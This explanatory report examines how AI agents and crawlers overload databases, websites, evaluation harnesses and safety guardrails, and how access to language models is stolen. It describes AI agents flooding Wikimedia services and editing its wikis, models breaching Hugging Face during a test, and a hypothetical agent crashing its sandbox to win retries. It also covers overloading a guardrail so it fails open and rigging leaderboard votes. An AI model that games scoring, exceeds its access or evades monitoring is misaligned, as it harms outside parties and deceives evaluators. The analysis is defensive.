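Agents that change data can add more work by trying out several versions. Liu and colleagues observed that at Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times as many branches (separate working copies of a database) as people did. The agents also undid their changes 50 times as often.

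Much of the work is repetitive. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini made 50 independent attempts at each question. The database breaks each query into smaller steps, and often less than 10 to 20% of the steps across these attempts were distinct. A database that kept and reused intermediate results could avoid much of the repeated work. All 50 attempts had the same goal, so the saving would probably be smaller for agents working on different questions.

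### Query cost limits, replicas and shared results

Before running a query, many databases estimate how much work it will take, based on how many rows each step is likely to read. An operator can set the database to reject any query whose estimate is above a limit. The estimates can be badly wrong when data is unevenly distributed, so the database also needs a time limit to stop queries that pass the first check but take far more work than estimated.

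These limits can block legitimate work. An accountant preparing an annual report may need to read an entire table, and a limit low enough to stop a careless agent could also stop the accountant. The operator can set a lower limit for agents, but an agent that works through its user's account may be hard to distinguish from the user. A limit on each query also doesn't stop an agent from sending thousands of queries that each stay under it.

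An agent whose query is rejected may try a slightly different one. Liu and colleagues propose sending the agent an estimate of how much work the query would take, along with a suggestion, such as asking about California instead of the whole United States. They also propose that the database give approximate answers to exploratory queries and postpone those queries when more important work is waiting. The proposals are for a new kind of database, and the paper reports no tests of them under load. Their experiment with hints suggests that better information reduces the number of queries, but by less than a fifth.

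Read replicas, which are read-only copies of a database, can keep agents' queries off the main system. The operator has to pay for the extra machines, and a replica is usually slightly behind the original. An agent that changes a record and then checks it on a replica may see the old value and repeat the change. Agents can also still slow down people who use the same replicas, so the operator may need to reserve some for each group.

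Storing results for reuse is cheaper than running more machines, but the results can become outdated. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent relies on a saved note about which tables hold sales figures, but someone has since added another table. Sharing results between agents that work for different people can also reveal private information. An operator can keep each user's results separate, but then loses much of the saving.

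### Crawlers and agents on Wikimedia's servers

Unlike a company's database, a public website has to serve strangers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reports on its MediaWiki site that bots make about 35% of pageviews but cause at least 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. Per pageview, bots therefore cause at least 3.4 times as much of this traffic as people. Readers mostly visit popular pages, which Wikimedia caches near them, but bots also request obscure pages, which the main data centres have to serve directly.

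The Wikimedia Foundation attributes most of the increase in traffic since 2024 to crawlers that collect training data for language models. Three of its staff, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024 (quoted in Pixel Envy's *How Crawlers Impact the Operations of the Wikimedia Projects*). The trend extends beyond Wikimedia. Benjamin's *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (2026) reports that visits from AI harvesting bots rose by more than 60% in a year, based on data from the company 51Degrees.

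On 5 October 2026, Wikimedia said that agents it believes OpenAI operated had sent millions of automated requests and crawled millions of pages. It said they had also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, a public search tool for the database of facts behind Wikipedia. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) describes a partial outage of that service in May, when half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old.

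Wikimedia said only that the agents' traffic "may have contributed" to the outage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The number of queries alone isn't enough to determine whether it did. If spread evenly over a month, 500,000 queries would amount to about one every five seconds, which could be harmless. The same number within a few hours, or a smaller number of very complex queries, could have a much larger effect.

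### A crawler that multiplied requests

Attackers can also use a program that fetches pages on request to overload a third party's website. In January 2025, the security researcher Benjamin Flesch reported a flaw in ChatGPT's web crawler that allowed this (advisory reproduced in AI Incident Database, 2025). One of ChatGPT's interfaces accepted a list of links and immediately sent a separate request for each one. It did not limit the length of the list, remove duplicates or restrict the number of simultaneous connections to one website.

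An attacker could therefore send one request to OpenAI and have its servers send many to somebody else's website. Claburn, reporting for The Register, put this amplification at 20 to 5,000 times or more. Flesch rated the flaw's severity 8.6, or high, but demonstrated it with only 50 requests to his own server. Claburn noted that the flood of requests might not take down a given site.

Flesch said that OpenAI and Microsoft, whose cloud hosted the crawler, ignored or dismissed his reports until journalists wrote about the flaw. CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites* describes an update in which he said OpenAI had since disabled the interface.

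Removing duplicate links would have only partly fixed the problem. People can write the same address in several ways, as Flesch pointed out, and an attacker can invent thousands of different addresses on one site. The crawler also needs limits on links per request and on traffic to each website. A token bucket, which allows short bursts but limits the average rate over time, would let an agent open several pages at once but prevent it from sending thousands of requests. An honest user who wants an agent to read a whole archive would have to wait longer.

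A company that runs many agents can reduce traffic further by fetching a page once and sharing the copy among them. The copy may be outdated when an agent uses it, which matters more for a stock price than for an encyclopedia article. Pages that require a login need a separate copy for each user, because they may show each user different information.

### Crawler limits and their cost to readers

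Website owners can't rely on visitors to limit their own requests. Wikimedia announced limits on automated requests in March 2026, when about 33% of requests to its APIs came from unidentified sources. Anonymous programs get a low limit and identified programs get a higher one (Tweed, 2026, *Add support for new global API limits*). Bots approved by Wikipedia's volunteer community are exempt.

The foundation warned that the limits might slow a few legitimate tools that send requests at very high rates. Identification also makes caching less effective, because Wikimedia can serve more anonymous requests from its caches. It had advised programs not to log in for this reason. Tweed didn't expect a significant effect at current levels of use, but said the foundation would work on better caching for logged-in requests.

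Caches work least well when many people want a page that keeps changing. According to slides by the Wikimedia Foundation, this happens during major news events, such as the announcement of Pope Leo XIV in May 2025. Readers rush to one article while editors keep updating it, and each edit makes the cached copy obsolete. Keeping the old copy for a few more minutes would reduce the load, but readers would miss the latest corrections.

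Limits also depend on recognising bots, many of which pretend to be people. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that much of an apparent rise in human visits came from bots designed to avoid detection. Some crawlers send their requests through home internet connections, so blocking those IP addresses can also shut out the households that use them. Wikimedia acknowledges that its measures can also affect legitimate users.

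Protective rules can block the wrong traffic even when no bot is disguising itself. In an incident report, OpenAI said that automated security rules had wrongly blocked files needed to display ChatGPT's answers. The company estimated that up to 20% of page loads failed to show responses during the incident, although the model had generated them. OpenAI has since turned off automatic blocking on the domains that serve those files.

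## Overloading evaluations and monitoring

An overloaded part of an evaluation system can also lose an answer that an agent has already generated, so the agent gets a zero on a task it solved. Companies use evaluation scores to choose models and to decide whether a new model is safe to release.

An attacker might overload an evaluation to lower a rival's score or delay a safety test. MAESTRO lists disrupted testing as a threat, but there is hardly any public evidence that anyone has deliberately overloaded an AI evaluation. The closest measurements come from accidental failures, an experiment with memory limits, and simulated attacks on public leaderboards.

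### Five places where a test run can fail

Overload looks different at each stage of an evaluation harness, which typically queues tasks, calls the model under test, runs its actions in sandboxes, grades the outcome and stores the result.

If the queue is full or an account has used up its allowance, the server usually refuses the request with an error. This wastes time but doesn't distort a score, because nothing has run yet.

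A refused call to the model can do more harm, because the task is already under way. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models ran companies in a simulated supply chain and ordered stock in each period. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed, as did 8 calls to a model called Luna. The harness treated each failed call as an order of zero and recorded a rule violation, so the models appeared to break rules when they had made no decision. The calls to Luna had hit a limit of 20 requests a minute, and they stopped failing once the harness kept to that limit.

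Seven DeepSeek calls failed in the next round for a different reason. In each one, the model used 12,000 output tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. An evaluator could reasonably count these failures against the model, but the harness treated them as missing orders, just like the earlier failures.

In the sandbox, a container may start too slowly or run out of memory. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), a test of command-line agents, some containers took so long to start that no agent could begin. The researchers ran only four tasks at a time, partly to avoid overloading their machine. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analysed why agents fail on Terminal-Bench, another set of command-line tasks, and excluded roughly 27% of the original trials because of infrastructure errors such as sandbox crashes and provider interruptions.

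The grader is often a language model too, so it can hit rate limits, and a long answer could keep it busy much as a decoy puzzle does. The *Scoring Policy* for Inspect, an open-source evaluation harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says that if the grader replies without a usable verdict, Inspect leaves the task unscored and does not ask again. If the call to the grader fails altogether, Inspect records an error, and a retry can rerun the whole task, including the agent's work. A brief overload of a cheap grader can therefore make the evaluator pay for an expensive agent run twice.

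Finally, the harness may crash before it has saved its results. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect keeps unsaved results in a separate database for three days after the process ends, and an evaluator can use it to rebuild the log. Tasks that always hang can still trap a run in a cycle, because they hang again each time someone kills the process and retries. The evaluator can end the cycle by recording those tasks as errors. Inspect can block this if too many tasks are unfinished, which prevents a run cut short by a provider outage from being marked as a completed evaluation with most of its results missing.

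### How ten timeouts change a score

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It finishes 90, 60 of them correctly, and times out on the other 10. Its score depends on how the evaluator handles the timeouts.

| Treatment of the 10 timeouts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Grade whatever the agent left behind (1 passes) | 61 / 100 | 61% |
| Run them again (4 pass) | 64 / 100 | 64% |
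| Drop them | 60 / 90 | 66.7% |

The pass counts in the second and third rows are assumptions, but the second row's count is realistic because 11.8% of timed-out runs passed in *Benchmarks as Software*. A competing agent that solved 63 of 100 tasks with no timeouts would rank higher under the first two rules and lower under the other two.

The fairest way to score tasks that time out depends on why they timed out. If the agent was slow, a timeout is a failure. If the test machine was overloaded, running the tasks again gives a better estimate. Dropping the tasks tends to inflate the agent's score, because long tasks are more likely to time out and are probably harder than the rest.

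An evaluator who can't rerun the tasks can at least report the range of possible scores. The score would have been 60% if all ten missing tasks had failed and 70% if all had passed, so the range is as wide as the share of missing results. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs in its additional experiments received a score, so the missing 11 could change an overall pass rate by only about half a percentage point. If an evaluator left out 27% of runs, the range would be 27 points wide.

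Recent benchmarks mostly try to separate the agent's failures from the test system's. *MultiVerse* (2026) marks failures of the provider, container or grader for a retry instead of scoring them, but an agent that uses up its budget fails the task. *TerminalWorld* publishes two pass rates, one over all tasks and one that excludes tasks where the harness failed before the agent could start.

Allowing retries after a crash can also reward an agent for causing one. Suppose an agent solves half its tasks and can crash the sandbox whenever it is about to fail. With one fresh attempt after each crash, its pass rate would rise to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on computer infrastructure, prevents this by retrying only failures that happen before the agent starts work. After that, it still grades runs that time out, and gives a zero if the environment is too damaged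 to grade. An honest agent can therefore fail a task because its sandbox broke midway through no fault of its own.

In Inspect, the same overload can produce different scores depending on whether tasks reach a time limit or end in API errors. If ten tasks reach a time limit, Inspect grades them, nearly always as incorrect, and the agent in the example scores 60%. If the same ten tasks end in API errors, Inspect by default stops the run at the first one. If the evaluator allows errors in up to 10% of tasks, Inspect leaves those ten out and the agent scores 66.7%, but an eleventh error makes the run fail. The evaluator can also set Inspect to grade tasks that end in errors, which brings the two scores closer together.

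Retries and averages can hide failures. UK AISI warns that if a bug affects only certain inputs, retries give those tasks extra attempts, so they may pass more often. Inspect can also run each task several times and average the results. If one run is correct and the judge fails to score another, the default average gives the task full marks and the summary counts no unscored tasks. The failure is still recorded in the log of that run.

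### How memory limits affect coding scores

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how much a shortage of computing resources can change a score. As many as 6% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks failed on Anthropic's cluster because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The cluster gave each container exactly the recommended resources and killed it the moment it used more, so a brief spike in memory use could end a task. The system used for the benchmark's official leaderboard allows such spikes.

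Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with six resource settings, three of which show the pattern.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as recommended | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | Within random variation |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

The first increase in resources prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed agents were not on track to solve their tasks. Between the second and third settings, errors fell by 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of that gain.

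Anthropic attributes the rest to agents using methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large collection of standard software and ran out of memory under tight limits. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory. Tight limits therefore favour models that use resources sparingly, while generous limits favour models that make good use of extra resources.

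The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents repair software. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, increasing the memory fivefold raised scores by 1.54 points.

These results suggest that an attacker who caused a few extra crashes would barely change a score. A severe shortage could change a ranking, since leading models are often only a few points apart. But Anthropic varied fixed limits, with no attacker competing for the machine, so the experiment is weak evidence of how easily an outsider could cause a shortage.

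Anthropic recommends setting a container's guaranteed memory separately from the limit at which it is killed. It also recommends doubting score differences of less than 3 points unless the evaluators document and match their setups. It has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model's API slows down under heavy traffic, but it hasn't formally measured this. A model's developer can reserve hardware for testing, while outside evaluators usually have to share it.

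### Time, token and cost limits in Inspect

Limits on each task stop a looping agent from using up the evaluator's time or money. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes limits on time, messages, model calls, tokens and cost. Inspect grades a task even if it reaches a limit, and usually marks it wrong, so an overload can still lower the score.

Inspect has two kinds of time limit to reduce this problem. Its "working" limit excludes time spent waiting for rate limits and other shared resources, while the other limits total time. Suppose an agent needs 10 minutes for a task and has 15. If the provider's rate limit makes it wait for 6 minutes, it would exceed a limit on total time but not a working limit. But the working limit can miss some activity, such as background processes in a sandbox, so a task could run much longer than intended. UK AISI therefore advises evaluators to set both limits,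 and gives an example with 10 minutes of work and 30 minutes in total. A long enough outage would still exceed the total limit, and the unfinished task would be marked wrong.

The effect of a token limit also depends on which tokens are counted. By default, Inspect counts every token, including history that the model rereads. The agent in the earlier example, with a 2,000-token prompt and 5,000-token tool results, would exceed a limit of 500,000 on its fifteenth call. Counting only output tokens is fairer to agents with long histories, but padded tool results would then hardly affect the count.

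A cost limit covers both input and output at their actual prices. With a limit of $2 per task, 100 tasks should cost about $200 at most if each runs once. The total could be slightly higher, because Inspect checks the limit only when the agent calls the model, and one expensive call can exceed it. To set a cost limit, the evaluator has to supply prices for every model in the test, or Inspect reports an error.

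### CritPt's ten submissions a day

A public grading service has to limit outside users as well as agents. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark of unpublished physics research problems. They keep the answers to 70 of the problems private and run a server that grades other people's submissions. The server accepts only complete batches of 70 answers, allows each account ten submissions in 24 hours, and returns only the fraction of correct answers.

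These rules mainly keep users from finding the answers by repeated guessing. If the server graded one problem at a time, a user could keep guessing until a guess was right. When it grades only complete batches, a user can still change one answer and see whether the score rises by 1/70 (1.4 percentage points), but the daily limit allows only a few such tests a day.

The same rules limit the load on the server. The server runs the submitted code in a sandbox with limited memory and a default timeout of 30 seconds. If every answer ran for the full 30 seconds, one account could use 10 × 70 × 30 = 21,000 seconds, or just under six hours, of sandbox time a day. Some problems have longer timeouts, so the true maximum is somewhat higher. Without a daily limit, a single account could keep many sandboxes busy all the time.

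Honest users lose some flexibility. A lab that finds a formatting mistake in one answer has to submit all 70 again, and a lab comparing eleven versions of a model has to wait until the next day for the last result.

Someone could get around a per-account limit by using many accounts. The benchmark's second version, described in Artificial Analysis' *API Documentation (Free API)*, makes this harder by grading only for approved labs and researchers. The default limit is still ten requests a day. The reply now also includes how many gradings timed out and how many failed because of a judge error, so a lab can see whether a low score coincided with server problems.

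### Flooding a public leaderboard with votes

Leaderboards that depend on public votes can't easily restrict access to approved researchers. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, compares answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. An attacker who floods the site with votes can change that ranking without disrupting its servers.

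*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) simulated this attack on the site's historical votes. The attacker first trains a simple classifier to recognise the target model's writing, which worked more than 95% of the time for most models, and then votes for the target whenever it appears. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes but 206,000 prompts, because the site chooses models at random and the target rarely appeared. Those prompts would also have produced 412,000 model answers, which someone would have had to pay for.

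The researchers estimate the cost of an attack as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + (cost of the classifier)

N is the number of actions, such as prompts, m is the number allowed per account, and the brackets round up to a whole number of accounts. Without any defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the attacker pays only about $440 for the classifier. If each account costs a dollar and can send only 100 prompts (both made-up figures), the attacker needs 2,060 accounts and the total rises to $2,500.

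A daily limit raises the cost less if the attacker is patient. At 100 prompts per account per day, 20 accounts could send all 206,000 prompts in 103 days for about $460. By then the ranking would probably have changed, and the site would have had months to notice the pattern.

Requiring a new prompt for each action could cost the attacker much more, because a classifier works best on prompts the attacker has prepared in advance. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate a cost of $2.20 per prompt. Using a new one every time would take 206,000 prompts and cost about $450,000. If the attacker could reuse each prompt until the target appeared and they voted, they would need only 3,127 prompts, at a cost of about $6,900. To impose the higher cost, the site would have to reject repeated prompts even when no vote was cast.

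Honest users would notice a tight limit on prompts. The researchers suggest that a site could set the limit at the median number of prompts per user, but that would restrict about half of all users. Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive to create, but people may use the site differently when they aren't anonymous.

More efficient attacks need fewer prompts, which makes rate limits less effective. A model's rating depends on its opponents' ratings, so votes between two other models can also move it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used this to promote a model with votes from any matchup. In simulations on about 1.7 million historical votes, they could improve rankings with hundreds of rigged votes. They note that daily limits per IP address could effectively block the simpler attack, which can need more than 10,000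 prompts to gain one place. A few hundred votes would be much easier to spread over several days or connections.

A leaderboard with more votes is harder to manipulate, but perhaps not by as much as its size suggests. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes out of 100,000, and that the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the total. LMArena's main text leaderboard has over 5 million votes, so the same gain there might take up to 100,000. Min and colleagues needed far fewer than that proportion would predict, probably because the number also depends on how close the models' scores are. Fleisig and colleagues found that models just below a cluster of slightly higher scores were the easiest to move.

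They also describe a method in which every vote is honest. A user who wants to promote a model asks questions only in a language it handles well, then votes for the better answer. As few as 500 extra prompts moved some models in the rankings, so a limit on the number of votes would do little. Giving each group of similar prompts equal weight would probably work better.

All three studies were simulations, and none tried to change a live ranking. When Huang, Nasr and colleagues published theirs in January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and rate limits, so the $440 estimate is for a less protected site.

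### When a safety check is unavailable

Monitoring can fail during ordinary work as well as in tests. Many companies use a guardrail, a separate program or model that checks an agent's actions and blocks unsafe ones. *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows that attackers can overload the guardrail. The company must then either stop the agent until the guardrail is available again (failing closed) or let it continue unchecked (failing open).

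If the agent fails closed, anyone who can overload the guardrail can also stop the agent. Even a slow guardrail can make an agent almost useless. Chang and colleagues measured an average of 25 tool calls per request. If the guardrail checks every call, a two-second check adds 50 seconds to each request, and a 30-second check adds over 12 minutes. With customers waiting, operators may be tempted to switch the check off.

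If the agent fails open, an attacker can overload the guardrail for a few seconds and get a harmful action through. Failing open is usually more dangerous than failing closed, because service returns when the overload ends, but a stolen file or a payment may be impossible to recover.

A company can make the choice separately for each type of action. An agent could keep reading public documents while the host logs its actions for later review, but wait before sending a message, deleting data or spending money. This keeps some of the service available, but someone has to classify the tools in advance, and a mistake could leave a dangerous tool unchecked.

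Waiting actions can cause a second overload if the host submits them all at once when the guardrail recovers, so the host should release them gradually. It should also avoid repeating an action whose outcome is uncertain. For example, a payment may have gone through even though the confirmation never arrived. *From Evidence to Action* follows a similar rule in its tests, retrying brief connection errors but never automatically repeating an action with consequences.

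If an outage interrupts safety testing before a release, the developer has to either extend the deadline, which delays the release, or release the model with part of the testing missing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model, and that they often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers. With only five days, a one-day outage takes up a fifth of the testing time. Giving each tester a separate allowance would at least prevent one tester's heavy use from blocking the others.

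An evaluation can also harm people outside it. During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. If monitoring fails during a test of dangerous abilities, the evaluator should therefore pause the agent and cut off its network access, even if that means losing the run.

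## Stolen accounts and exposed model servers

LLMjacking, the theft of access to a language model, takes two main forms. Attackers can steal the key to an account with a paid service, so that the charges go to the account holder. They can also look for model servers that anyone on the internet can use without logging in. This doesn't require exploiting a software flaw, and the server's owner often gets no bill that would reveal the theft.

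### From a leaked key to a paying customer

The cloud-security company Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described attackers who broke into a web application through a known flaw, stole cloud credentials from it, and used them to try to reach Claude models on Amazon's cloud.

A thief first has to find out what a stolen key gives access to. These attackers had a script that checked keys for ten AI services without running any real prompts. On Amazon's service, it sent a deliberately invalid request, and the type of error that came back showed whether the account could use the model.

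A thief can sell access through a reverse proxy, a program that holds a pool of keys and uses them to forward customers' requests. Customers never see the keys, so they can't take them and stop paying. Brucato found a reference to such a program in the attackers' code, and requests that matched it. This suggests that the attackers meant to sell access, but doesn't show that they did.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports what people did with stolen access over the following months. About 95% of the recorded prompts involved role-play with a fictional character, much of it sexual. One user at a university in Russia, where sanctions restrict access to such services, wanted help with a project on chatbots. Some thieves check whether an account records prompts and avoid it if it does, so the sample leaves out the most careful ones.

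Microsoft provided better evidence of resale when it sued a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, the group collected keys that customers had accidentally made public. "Creators" wrote tools for abusing the AI services, and "providers" adapted the tools and supplied them, often at several price levels, to "users", who generated content with them. Much of it was sexual images of celebrities, which the services' safeguards should have blocked.

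Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a court in Virginia in December 2024, and a court order let it seize a website the group relied on. After Microsoft seized the site and the court filings were unsealed in January 2025, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and a group that might have stolen millions from Microsoft's cloud service. The sender may have wanted to damage a rival, so these figures are weak evidence of the group's size. Microsoft later named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

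By January 2026, sellers were also looking for open servers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes an operation with a scanner that finds model servers, a validator that tests them, and a marketplace that resells access to more than 30 model providers. The validator usually reached a server two to eight hours after public scanning activity. The marketplace advertised on Discord and Telegram, accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency, and charged 40 to 60% less than the normal price. If a buyer gets $100 worth of use from a stolen key at a 50% discount, the buyer pays $50 and the key's owner is charged the full $100.

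Cohen and Fogel of Pillar Security call this the first publicly documented campaign of its kind. Microsoft had already described organised resale a year earlier, so the main new element is the systematic search for exposed servers. Cohen and Fogel attribute the operation to someone using the alias "Hecker", partly because that name appeared in the greeting on the marketplace's administration page.

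Their count of 35,000 attack sessions is a poor measure of the operation's size. The sessions took place on honeypots, decoy systems that researchers set up to attract attackers, so no customer lost anything in them. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from what the researchers consider a separate campaign, whose operators were looking for MCP servers. These servers can give an intruder access to a company's files and databases as well as its models.

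### Google keys that became secrets after publication

A key can also become valuable after its owner has published it on purpose. For over a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Maps weren't secret and could go in a webpage's source code. The keys identified the project to bill for the maps. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that Google's Gemini models accepted the same type of key.

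Suppose a shop put a Google Maps key on its website, and years later one of its developers turned on Gemini in the same Google project. Unless someone had restricted the key to Maps, it now worked for Gemini too, and Google sent no warning. Anyone who copied the key from the page could run up charges, use up the shop's Gemini quota, or read files the shop had uploaded to Gemini.

Leon searched an archive of public webpages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys that worked this way. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. Thieves could have used any of these keys, but the count doesn't measure how many they did use.

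Google first said the behaviour was intended. A week later, after seeing examples from its own websites, it reclassified the report as a bug and began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Gemini has rejected unrestricted keys of the old type since 19 June 2026. Google planned to have Gemini reject all old keys by September and to replace them with keys that by default work only with Gemini. The change fixes the underlying fault, because a key meant for a public page can no longer gain access to a paid model. A developer can still publish a new key by mistake, though Google says it will act quickly on leaked keys.

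### Worst-case estimates and reported bills

The best-known figure for the cost of LLMjacking is a loss of over $46,000 a day. Brucato calculated it from the price of Claude 2 and the most that an account could use:

500,000 tokens a minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

This estimate assumes that the thief uses the full allowance in four regions of Amazon's cloud all day. It also averages the input and output prices, which assumes equal numbers of input and output tokens. If nearly all the tokens were input, as in a long chat where the host resends the history, the total would be about half as much. Sysdig later put the possible cost at more than $100,000 a day, mainly because newer models such as Claude 3 Opus were more expensive. Both figures are estimates of possible costs, not amounts taken from a victim's bill.

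Sysdig also measured actual use. Over several months it saw more than 85,000 requests to models on Amazon's service, including 61,000 within three hours on 11 July 2024 and 15,000 on another day that month. If each request in the three-hour burst used 2,000 tokens (a made-up figure) at the price above, the burst cost about $1,950, compared with $5,760 for three hours at the worst-case rate. The thieves could therefore use the models heavily for a short time, but they made only about 9,000 requests outside those two days.

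After the disclosure about Google keys, Truffle Security collected three reports of much larger losses. A small-business owner in Canada reported a $10,000 bill, a developer on Reddit reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours, and another developer said in a chat that an attacker had run up $1 million.

| Figure | Source | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $46,080 a day | Brucato | Calculated maximum |
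| Over $100,000 a day | Sysdig | Estimated maximum for a more expensive model |
| 61,000 requests in three hours | Sysdig | Measured use, without a cost |
| $10,000 | Truffle Security | Victim's account, by email |
| $82,000 in 48 hours | Truffle Security | Victim's account, on Reddit |
| $1 million | Truffle Security | Victim's account, in a chat |

The loss in the Reddit case works out to $41,000 a day, close to Brucato's maximum, so a loss of that size seems possible on an account with high limits. But people with shocking bills are the most likely to post about them, so we can't infer the typical loss from three such reports. Many victims may lose a few dollars and never find out.

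The account holder owes the money at first, but if the provider waives the charge, the provider bears the cost of the computing. The account holder's agents may also have to wait until the account's limit resets or the provider raises it.

### How many servers are open

Most counts of exposed servers concern Ollama, a popular free program for running language models on one's own hardware. It has no built-in login. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but an owner can open it to the internet by changing a single setting. People often do this to reach the model from another computer.

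SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study done with the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. The number open at any one time was much smaller. The scans found 36% of the hosts only once, while 13%, about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. The total may also count some machines more than once, because home internet addresses change.

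An open server may also be useless to a thief. In an earlier count, Censys' *Ollama Drama* found about 10,600 exposed Ollama servers and sent each one two simple questions. About 1,500, or 14%, answered at least one. The others may have had no model loaded or been too slow, for example. SentinelLABS' later count of 175,000 hosts includes a more capable group of 5,000 that were available 87% of the time on average and usually had one or two models running. That group matters more than the total to someone who wants a dependable supply of free computing.

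These servers mostly run small models, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the leading commercial models. Small models are good enough for spam or simple coding, but a thief who wants the best models needs a stolen key or access to a gateway that holds one.

### Why an open server leaves no billing trail

A paid provider counts every token and links it to a key so that it can charge the right account. A self-hosted server does not need to do this because nobody pays by the token. It may have no user accounts and, unless the owner has set up logging, no record of who sent what.

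The extra cost can also be too small to notice. If a thief keeps a GPU busy all day and it draws an additional 300 watts, the owner pays for an extra 7.2 kilowatt-hours, or $1.44 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company that rents its GPUs by the month pays the same rent whether or not a stranger uses them. Its bill rises only if it has set the system to add machines automatically, or if it has to rent more because its own staff find the service too slow.

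Slowness is often the larger cost. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes an attacker who sent a honeypot a prompt of 140,000 characters, which is roughly 35,000 tokens. Llama-3-8B, a smaller relative of the 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, needs 131,072 bytes of KV cache per token at 2 bytes per number. If a server accepted the whole prompt, its cache would take up

131,072 × 35,000 ≈ 4.6 billion bytes, or 4.6 GB

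On a home graphics card with 12 GB of memory, that could leave little room for the owner's requests. A hijacker can therefore cause a denial of service without intending to.

An open gateway costs its owner more because it passes requests on to paid providers. LiteLLM, a popular gateway, accepts any key unless the operator has set a master key, and some operators leave the documentation's example key in place. Zenity Labs found attackers trying such keys. There is a billing trail in this case, but it leads to the gateway's owner. The provider sees a valid customer sending requests from the usual address, so only the gateway's own logs can show where they came from.

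Researchers who find an open server may be unable to warn anyone. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16 to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. Many others were on home connections, with no security team to contact and no cloud provider to switch the server off.

### From free chat to attack tools

In 2024, most recorded use of stolen access to AI models was for entertainment, and thieves still use it that way. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a researcher disguised a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, as a powerful AI server. An internet search engine listed it within three hours, and the first suspicious requests came an hour later. Visitors asked it to write an erotic novel and to process technical documentation for a microprocessor.

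The decoy received more than 113,000 requests in a month, but only 23% specifically targeted AI systems. In the last week there were 175 active attempts to use the model, or 25 a day. Most requests are automatic scans, so a large number of them doesn't prove theft. By the third week, one scanning tool had begun sending simple abstract questions to test whether a real model was answering.

In 2026, attackers also began using other people's models to run hacking tools. That spring, Zenity Labs saw three operators connect such tools to its honeypots. The first told the model to attack a real French auction site, but Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt. The second sent definitions for 150 hacking tools without naming a target, and the third sent instructions for reverse-engineering websites along with test messages such as "hello".

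*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) gives the most detailed account. On 12 June, someone connected an exposed Ollama server to a program that scans a computer for weaknesses, writes code to exploit them and tries to break in. The model made the decisions at each stage. The program sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could see how it worked. It also requested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which an Ollama server can't provide. Clark concludes that the operator had switched the program from a paid service to a free one.

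The tool's author was still developing it, adding and rewriting parts during the first session, which lasted more than eight hours. Its targets were all on private networks and included practice applications and addresses of a kind used by a hacking-training site. Clark acknowledges that the tool could have a legitimate purpose. The case shows that someone used free access to another party's model to develop an attack tool, but not that the tool harmed anyone else.

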